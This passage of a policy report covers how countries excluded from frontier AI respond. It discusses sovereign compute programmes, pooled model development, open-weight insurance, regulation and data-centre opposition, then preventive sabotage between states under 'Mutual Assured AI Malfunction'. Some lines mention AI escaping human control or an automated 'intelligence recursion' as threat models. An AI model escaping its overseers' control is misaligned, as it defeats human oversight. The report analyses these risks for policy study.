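Beijing also restricts what its own companies buy. After Washington agreed to allow some H200 sales, Chinese officials discouraged the country's AI developers from buying the chip, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. The officials wanted demand to go to Chinese manufacturers. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as evidence that China does not put the race for the most capable AI above everything else. The policy could equally be a long-term bet that a country that depends on American chips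 will lose the race later.

The Chinese government can also decide which models leave the country. Developers must already pass a security assessment and register before offering a model to the public, and more than 700 models had cleared this process by the end of 2025. Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to add little to this system to control whether model weights cross the border. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against Washington could lose that insurance if, for example, someone used such a model to attack Chinese interests.

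Under a Chinese ban, anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep running it, so nobody would lose a service overnight, unlike under the American order of June. But they would not get the next version, and at the present rate of progress an old model falls well behind within a year.

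## How excluded countries and publics respond

America's allies have depended before on a system that Washington could deny them. The US military runs GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. After that, it kept the means to deny the service in a crisis. The European Union responded by building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Russia restored its GLONASS system and China launched BeiDou, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies will duplicate a system they could lose access to, because they never fully trust a promise to maintain it.

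European governments approved the Galileo satellite navigation system in 2002, and it began serving the public in December 2016. Europe gained some influence long before that. The United States had lobbied against the project, but in 2004 it signed an agreement to make GPS and Galileo compatible.

Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than satellite navigation. A navigation satellite launched in 2016 can still be in use today, but AI models need replacing much sooner. A satellite signal also serves any number of receivers at no extra cost, while every answer from a model uses compute. A country that wanted its own frontier AI would have to keep paying to train new models and run them.

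### National programmes

The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre nearly $40 billion. A buyer also needs engineers who know how to train frontier models, and few work outside the leading companies.

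Most G20 governments now have a budget for "sovereign AI", but the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the funding governments have disclosed. About 70% of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Governments that build national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies typically still use American chips.

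The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It developed the Falcon family of open-weight models and agreed with Washington on a framework for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Britain, more modestly, increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold in a year. Its main machine, Isambard-AI, draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain does not claim in official documents to be trying to match the frontier.

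In November 2026 French President Macron proposed raising about €50 billion over five years for the French developer Mistral and giving it a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). At Woodward and Rogoyski's price, the gigawatt alone would use up most of the money. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about that much power at one site. Stanciuc reported in June, in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026), that much of the money for French data centres comes from abroad, including up to €75 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

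On December 2 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought European political and business leaders to Paris. Eight companies, including Airbus, Siemens and ASML, promised joint AI projects, and Mistral and ASML said they would develop computing capacity in Europe. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that the French presidency estimated the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035. But UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026) reports that Macron acknowledged the projects had no timelines or budgets yet, so the estimate has little support.

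### What would self-sufficiency cost?

Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mostly from the United States, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). In CEPA's *Digital Sovereignty*, Nicklas Lundblad, who used to lead Google DeepMind's policy work, gives the most detailed estimate of the cost of replacing these imports, about €3.6 trillion over ten years.

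| Item | Cost over ten years (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chip factories and their suppliers | 680 |
| Operating systems and office software | 300 |
| Cloud computing and AI | 500 |
| Services such as maps, video and search | 200 |
| Higher pay to keep 500,000 specialists | 250 |
| Lost output while Europe catches up | 1,700 |

Lundblad estimates the cost of reaching a European share of about 20% in the critical markets, and says it could vary by 40% either way. He thinks complete independence would cost €5–10 trillion or more. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence reached a total similar to his estimate for the 20% share, about $3 trillion, according to Harici's *Europe faces $3 trillion bill for tech sovereignty*.

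Almost half of Lundblad's total is lost output rather than spending. He assumes European companies would produce 1% less in each of the ten years because they would be using inferior technology. That is plausible if Europe made everyone switch to European systems, but the loss would be much smaller if only ministries, hospitals and power grids had to.

Few supporters of European technology are asking for the complete self-sufficiency whose cost Lundblad estimates. The EuroStack initiative, one of those supporters, calls it "neither feasible nor desirable". ECFR's *Get over your X* calls for "just enough" capability in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to stop other powers from using Europe's dependence against it. Lundblad would spend about €300 billion on partnerships with several countries so that no single one could cut Europe off. The disagreement is therefore about how much European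 capability is enough, and neither "just enough" nor "partnerships" settles that for frontier models.

### Sharing the cost of a frontier model

The cost of running a model depends on how many people use it, but training it costs the same whether it serves Belgium or the whole of Europe. Ten countries that share one training programme could therefore each pay a tenth. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo with 29 authors including Yoshua Bengio, bases its case for a joint programme on this point. It addresses "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some compute but can't stay at the frontier alone.

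The memo's cost projections start from a 2025 training run costing about $480 million and use a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. The table also shows what the same run would cost at the faster growth rate seen since 2020.

| Year | Leading training run, 2.4× a year ($ billion) | The same, 3.5× a year ($ billion) | Leading cluster ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
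| 2027 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

A group of rich countries could afford any of these sums. But the sums cover only one training run and one cluster, and a developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff.

According to the memo, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025 the six G7 members other than the United States had only 79,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in known clusters, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's single data centre at Horinger, although such counts miss many machines. Abecassis and colleagues place more hope in five planned European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. If every chip were as fast as Google's TPUv7, five sites with 100,000 chips each would provide about 1.15 million H100e, two-thirds of what OpenAI was already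 using in December 2025. That might be enough to train one competitive model, but according to the memo, members would probably have to invest much more to keep up.

Its most striking figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The list consists of people who tag themselves "machine learning" on Google Scholar, and many engineers who train frontier models publish too little to appear on it. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California counts toward the 87, as does a Chinese researcher at a Canadian university. The figure therefore counts people with ties to other countries, some of which may not join the partnership, and is weak evidence of who would move. The partnership may still find recruiting easier than it would have a decade ago, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite data showing that the number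 of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017.

Abecassis and colleagues say in a note that their plan also depends on continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. Pooling would reduce the cost of a frontier model, but Washington could still stop new chip deliveries. If it did, the partners could keep running the chips they already had but would fall behind.

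The memo cites Airbus, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER as precedents, with both strengths and weaknesses. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later, but they now expect research operations in 2034. An AI project could not survive delays like that, so the memo proposes a few core sites and leaders who can act without waiting for every government.

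French President Emmanuel Macron called for a "coalition of independents" at the United Nations on September 22, 2026, to share compute and investment and develop an open-source frontier model, according to Boursorama's *Macron appelle à redonner toute sa place à l'ONU* (2026). People often call this approach a "third way" between the United States and China. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) uses the term for open models that any country can run and adapt.

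Publishing the model would settle which members get to use it. It would also give them less reason to pay, because a country that contributed nothing could download it too. Macron leaves office in May 2027, so his successor would have to find most of the money.

### Leicht's criticism of half-measures

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes the blog *Threading the Needle*, thinks most sovereign AI programmes are a mistake. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that the drive for sovereignty is a badly judged reflex that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery", where they suffer the disruption AI causes but receive few of its gains. Leicht has recommended that they import frontier systems instead.

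Leicht also thinks a group of allied democracies should build frontier models of their own. In an interview with Tom Reed, he puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to compute, though over a longer period. Leicht calls anything less ambitious than the joint project "sovereignty-washing". His two recommendations are compatible if the aim is to avoid spending a few billion on a national model that nobody would choose to use.

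The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best yet on the subject, but warns that governments could take it as a reason to do nothing. If they believe only a $500 billion project would be enough, and lack the will for one, they may decide not to try. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes a middle course in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others make binding commitments to buy from one another's AI companies. That would give the companies customers and income they could borrow against.

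Leicht is right that a second-rate national model doesn't make a country a frontier power. But a hospital that loses its American model overnight only needs a replacement that works, and providing one costs a small fraction of $500 billion.

### Adapting models that already exist

The World Bank's advice to developing countries is nearly the opposite of Macron's. At the launch of the bank's annual report, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said, "They do not need large models or big data centers" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026). The bank wants them to adapt existing models to local languages, laws and businesses, which costs far less than building new ones. It estimates that AI could raise the productivity of jobs by 16.2% in developing countries, compared with 18.7% in advanced economies (The National, 2026).

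Financial Express reports that the bank also warns against pursuing complete sovereignty. It advises governments to use several suppliers instead, so that they can change models without rebuilding everything. This protects them if a supplier fails or raises its prices. But if the June 2026 order had covered every American developer, it would not have helped a country much unless that country had a supplier outside the United States or held a model of its own.

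Differences in national circumstances explain some of the conflict between the bank's advice and Macron's. Gill was speaking to countries that often lack reliable electricity, while France has nuclear power stations and Mistral. The bank also sees frontier development as a possible third step after adopting and adapting AI, with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples. Both are far richer than most of the bank's clients.

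### Open-weight models as insurance

An open-weight model protects a government from a foreign cutoff only if the government has machines to run it on. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough hardware to run sensitive government work and essential services costs between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs less than $10 million.

The value of open-weight models as insurance depends on how capable they are. By mid-2026 the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models in general ability. In late 2025 Abecassis and colleagues cited a gap of three months for certain capabilities and more than six months overall. 80,000 Hours' estimate of six and a half months is for Chinese models, whether open or closed. A gap of this size hardly matters for translating documents or answering citizens' questions, but it matters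 more in cyber defence, because the attackers may have the newer model.

British and American tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July showed a larger gap in security work. On average, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models got almost nine-tenths of the way. It still scored 32% on a separate test of attacking software, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. So a country that fell back on Kimi K3 would have had a capable general system, but one clearly weaker than the leading American models at security work.

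Moonshot, which developed the model, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips working together. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices for large clusters, 64 chips would cost about $2–3 million, and a national service would need many such sets. A government that downloads the weights but rents the chips from an American cloud company keeps its copy of the model but can still lose access to the chips needed to run it.

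New open models could also become unavailable. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of models that could help people build weapons. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and to practise switching to them.

### China's two answers

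China has had to replace both the models and the chips it can't buy. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes advanced chips with older lithography machines because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell its best ones to China. With the older machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In 2024 the state set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

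The money has bought China a chip industry that Washington can't shut down, though Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's. Beijing steered developers away from Nvidia's H200 because it is willing to accept a shortage now to become independent later.

Open-weight releases help with the same shortage. A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to serve every customer. When Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Alibaba publish a model, they gain foreign users who supply the chips themselves. In a survey of founders backed by the American investor Y Combinator, nearly half the companies ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, mainly on American cloud services or their own hardware.

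The developers give up income by publishing their models, but this doesn't have to be part of a government plan. A company that is behind often has good commercial reasons to give its product away, because a free product wins attention and makes it harder for the leaders to charge high prices.

Chinese open-weight releases have changed what American companies do. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. That August, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI was also competing with Meta and others, but pressure from an excluded country clearly contributed to the change.

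### Bargaining for access

Most countries will keep using American models, so they would benefit from firmer terms. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that they negotiate the kind of assurances governments use for energy and defence supplies. Under such an agreement, the US government would publish its criteria for cutting off a model, consult allies first, exempt their essential services and offer some remedy if it broke the terms.

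The allies need something to offer or threaten in return, which is an obvious problem. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* therefore recommends that some countries specialise in one part of the supply chain. But these chokepoints are hard to use against the United States. ASML's machines contain American components, so the United States could retaliate against the company. South Korea relies on American troops for its defence.

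Foreign customers have some influence because AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue outside the United States and would lose money in a long cutoff. In June, however, the government's order overrode Anthropic's commercial interests within hours.

A guarantee would still be worth having, because an official who had to consult the French and Japanese governments before cutting off access to a model might at least write a narrower order. Experience with GPS suggests that allies will also want a fallback, and having one should improve the terms they get.

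### Regulating foreign models where people use them

A country that can't build a frontier model can still decide who may sell one to its citizens. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service came back four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check and gave people a way to keep their data out of training. A single regulator in a medium-sized market got OpenAI to change its product, though the changes cost the company little.

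Companies can also refuse to offer their products in a market. In 2024 Meta kept a new image-and-text model out of the European Union, complaining that the rules were unpredictable. A regulator's leverage depends on whether the market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying, and whether the country can do without the product for a while.

To find out how far governments have used this power, Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They looked for rules on assessing serious risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses and reporting incidents. As of July 30, 2026, sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were binding law.

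Very few of the rules apply to the companies that build the models. Only the European Union and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require developers to assess serious risks, and only the European Union legally requires them to test their models. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Chile and Nigeria had only bills, and South Africa had nothing after withdrawing a draft policy in April.

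The study takes some of its categories from European law, which makes Europe's coverage look more complete than it might under other categories. It also counts provisions equally whether or not anyone enforces them. Even so, the evidence supports much of Leicht's argument that middle powers have little influence over how companies develop frontier models. He thinks these countries should focus on how people use the models. Most existing bans already do this, addressing uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

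Schwab and colleagues also report a dispute about whether strict European rules will spread. When Europe tightened its privacy law, companies had to rebuild their data systems and often used the new ones everywhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model worldwide and write longer documents for Europe. But some of the safety measures in Europe's code of practice apply to the model itself, and maintaining a less safe version for other markets would be expensive and odd. European rules are therefore most likely to help people elsewhere if they require changes to the model, and developers will fight those rules hardest.

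### Neighbours of data centres

Americans have the best access to frontier AI, but most have no more say in its development than a foreign company such as a French bank, and many are unhappy about this. Discontent becomes a conflict with the actors who control AI compute when it forces them to change how they build, sell or pay for something. People who live near data centres have been more successful than most at forcing such changes.

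Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months, according to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey published in August 2026. Opponents included supporters of both parties, and young adults had especially strong concerns. Residents can put pressure on the state commissions that approve electricity prices and on the councils that control land use, where a few hundred angry people at a meeting can matter a great deal.

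In August 2025 the council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer went ahead outside the city limits, but responded to the objections by switching to a cooling system that needs much less water. The same month, St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

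While other places still want the investment, a moratorium on data centres in one town probably usually sends the project to another and delays the company by some months. Companies have nevertheless started to pay for goodwill. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of supplying its data centres and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. These promises shift costs from residents to Microsoft but don't slow AI development much.

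Limits that cover a whole electricity grid are harder to avoid. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for several years because data centres were using so much of the country's electricity. When regulators allowed new connections again in December 2025, they required new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand. If many American states imposed similar limits, developers would have to build more slowly or go abroad, and the Gulf states would gain bargaining power.

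### Workers, universities and small developers

Unions have won concessions on AI, mostly from companies that use it. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or making writers use AI. The strike worked because the studios needed scripts. But a studio's employees can't strike against OpenAI, and OpenAI can sell to other customers.

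The workers with the most direct leverage over compute make the chips and build the data centres. In July 2024 the largest union at Samsung, which makes memory chips, began the first strike in the company's history. Samsung said production continued without disruption, which suggests that a modern chip plant needs few people from day to day. American construction unions could delay data centres but generally support them, since their members get the jobs. Labour is therefore divided, and the workers with the most leverage over compute have so far had little reason to fight those who control it.

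Universities have even less to withhold. In 2024 Princeton bought 300 H100s for research on language models. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million. The US government's pilot scheme to give researchers compute, which began in January 2024, relies partly on contributions from Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, so academics who want to study frontier models often depend on the companies whose products they are examining. Universities also train the people those companies hire, but they can hardly stop students from taking jobs that pay several times as much.

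Small developers found a better way to be heard in July, when the reports about limits on Chinese models appeared. The Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It asked officials to regulate models' capabilities and uses, and to leave Americans free to build on open models already available worldwide. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open-weight models on security grounds.

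The small companies could not have put much pressure on Washington alone, but they had powerful allies in Nvidia and Microsoft, which make money when people run open models. Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft rents out the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed models compete with these free ones, argued the opposite to officials that same week.

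## Sabotage and preventive force between rival states

Most excluded countries can only build, bargain or regulate. A country with strong armed forces can also damage a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. That could start a war, so a government would do this only if it feared something worse, such as falling behind its rival for good.

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee its result would both do better to divide the prize accordingly without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons they sometimes fight anyway. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. The second is the commitment problem. No court can hold a state to its promises, so a rising power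 can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. Even if its present leaders mean to be generous, the declining state has to consider what they or their successors could do. It may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning, which political scientists call preventive war. A dictator's allies face much the same choice when they decide whether to rebel before his next power grab.

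In a preemptive war, by contrast, a state strikes first because it believes it is about to be attacked. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive and preemptive war, and behind disputes over things that affect future power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. AI chips also affect future power, because a country that gives up chips in one bargain will be weaker in the next.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state have to divide a prize worth 100 now and another worth 100 later. If they fight now, each loses 15 and the winner takes both prizes. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 60% of 200 minus 15, or 105, to it. The rising state can try to prevent war by giving up the whole first prize. But when they divide the second, it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting for it then.

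| Declining state's chance of winning later | Most it can get now | What it can count on later | Total from peace | Value of war now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 25 | 125 | 105 |
| 20% | 100 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 105 |

With only a 10% chance of winning a later war, the declining state would lose more by fighting it than it could expect to gain, so the rising state can keep the whole second prize. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now. Yet both would gain from a peaceful split that gave the declining state 120 and the rising state 80, since war leaves them with 105 and 65 on average. The split fails because the rising state would have to hand over 20 later, when nobody could make it do so. If the declining state's chance fell only to 40%, its rival could easily offer enough to keep the peace. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014)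 therefore connects this kind of war with large shifts in power.

The example also suggests why preventive wars are rare. If war cost the declining state more than 20, it would choose peace even if it expected nothing later, and a nuclear war would cost far more than most prizes are worth. Doubt about whether the rival's project will succeed also discourages war. If the project failed, the declining state would keep its 60% chance, so it would fight only if it were at least 89% sure that the project would succeed.

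History fits this fairly well. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate on nearly the scale a nuclear power could.

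### What leaders would have to believe about AI

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to stop a rival. People who expect advanced AI to escape human control have a reason to stop any such project, including their own country's. Those who expect AI mainly to take over people's jobs have no reason to use force.

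Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the research organisation RAND study these pressures in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work points to a dilemma, because policymakers need to know how powerful AI could become, but those who believe it could become very powerful may be more willing to attack.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would change the balance so much. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligent attempt to disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, a state that lost the AI race would keep its nuclear deterrent and so have much less to fear from waiting.

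### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any great power to threaten to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think that if every great power expected this, none would bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think the leading AI powers are already in something like it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang joined Meta a few months after the paper came out.

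The threats escalate from spying on the rival project to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres, which could lead to a wider war. Governments would tell one another roughly which activities would lead to which response.

For mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to work, each side must be able to see how far the other's project has got, and must have a way of stopping it that the other side believes it would use. Both countries must also be able to survive an attack. Losing a training run does far less harm than losing a city, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. The projects themselves must stay vulnerable. Nuclear powers protect their missiles so that they can retaliate, but under MAIM a state that made its data centres impossible to attack would alarm everyone else.

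Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it stops a project before it succeeds, rather than threatening revenge after an attack. It can therefore work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect it to last only until states agree on ways of checking one another's projects, not for decades.

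They also think the threat is feasible. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe nearly the same situation under the name "Threat of Sabotage". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They argue that stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and the "breakout time" a state needs to move secretly past the permitted level. They are less hopeful than Hendrycks and Khoja, and rate the risk of war as high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI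 as medium, because two states that no longer feared each other might still rush to build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

### Red lines, hidden projects and speed

Deterrence is easier if each side knows what would provoke the other. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal doesn't yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also sees no clear threshold for an attack. He doubts the threat is credible, because there would be too many targets to destroy without nuclear weapons.

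Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They add that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, while research becomes automated gradually, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a company had crossed the threshold. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI coding agents may already mark the early stages of this automation.

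*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that states may also lack the evidence to decide whether to act. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre such as Huawei's at Horinger, but not what its chips are computing. Barnett and Scher point out that a huge training run would be fairly easy to find and disrupt, while a small amount of further training on an existing model might give no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous and want states to accept inspections, but until states do, MAIM depends on spying.

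MIRI also warns that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate is based on experience. A few months might be enough for a state to carry out a cyberattack it had already prepared, but would leave little time for the warnings and talks that are supposed to come first. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

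A government that expects to learn of a rival's AI progress too late to stop it has a reason to strike early. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not states adopt MAIM. Without agreed steps short of war, they argue, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They are probably right about the source of the danger, but it is less clear that MAIM reduces it, because preparations for limited sabotage can look like preparations for a much larger attack.

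Rehman and colleagues also argue that the punishment is too weak. A state that obeys loses its superintelligence programme, and a state that disobeys and suffers sabotage loses the same thing, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that tried would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research and show others what it intended.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher add that the victim may learn to close a gap after each successful attack, until no covert methods are left. AI companies therefore need security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but not rival governments. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that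 or explain it to its customers.

### Reassurance and resilience

Some researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do.) Their proposal is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would discourage limited attacks, but a rival that feared for its survival might plan a larger one instead.

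*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the commitment problem by asking how a leading state could show that it won't abuse its lead. The state could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, build hardware that prevents the systems from having certain capabilities, or restrict who may use the systems and for what. Fearon's argument implies that rivals should discount any rule that a later president could quickly cancel. They should give more weight to hardware limits if removing them would take months and others would notice.

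### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a race to build AGI would defeat its own purpose. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If they are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it.

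Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this danger. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity would reveal it. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but only in a race too close to leave anyone time for safety. Spying adds to the problem, because the American lead shrinks if Chinese agents can steal the results, and Beijing has more reason to use force if they can't.

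Even if nobody attacked it, a project could lose control of its AI or give the few people in charge enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two states are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their printed table reverses these values. With the values the text implies, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be above 50%.

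The argument works best against people who accept both of its starting assumptions. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, don't assume that governments understand superintelligence. They name three dangers of a race: a rival may win it, it may cause a war, and humans may lose control of AI. They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman about the danger of war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop it, and a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over work that looked harmless. Complacency about superintelligence could prevent a war, but it could also lead governments to ignore the danger of losing control.

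Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might provoke a similar response. They also fear that competition over AI could push a crisis over Taiwan into war, because so many advanced chips come from the island. They think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint to win that race might prompt China to join it.

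### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

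Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several large banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported problems. The disruption stayed mostly local, but in mid-September Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the damaged data centres in both countries were still offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently.

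A second reported attack is less certain. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) presents this as an Iranian claim, and a country at war has a motive to exaggerate.

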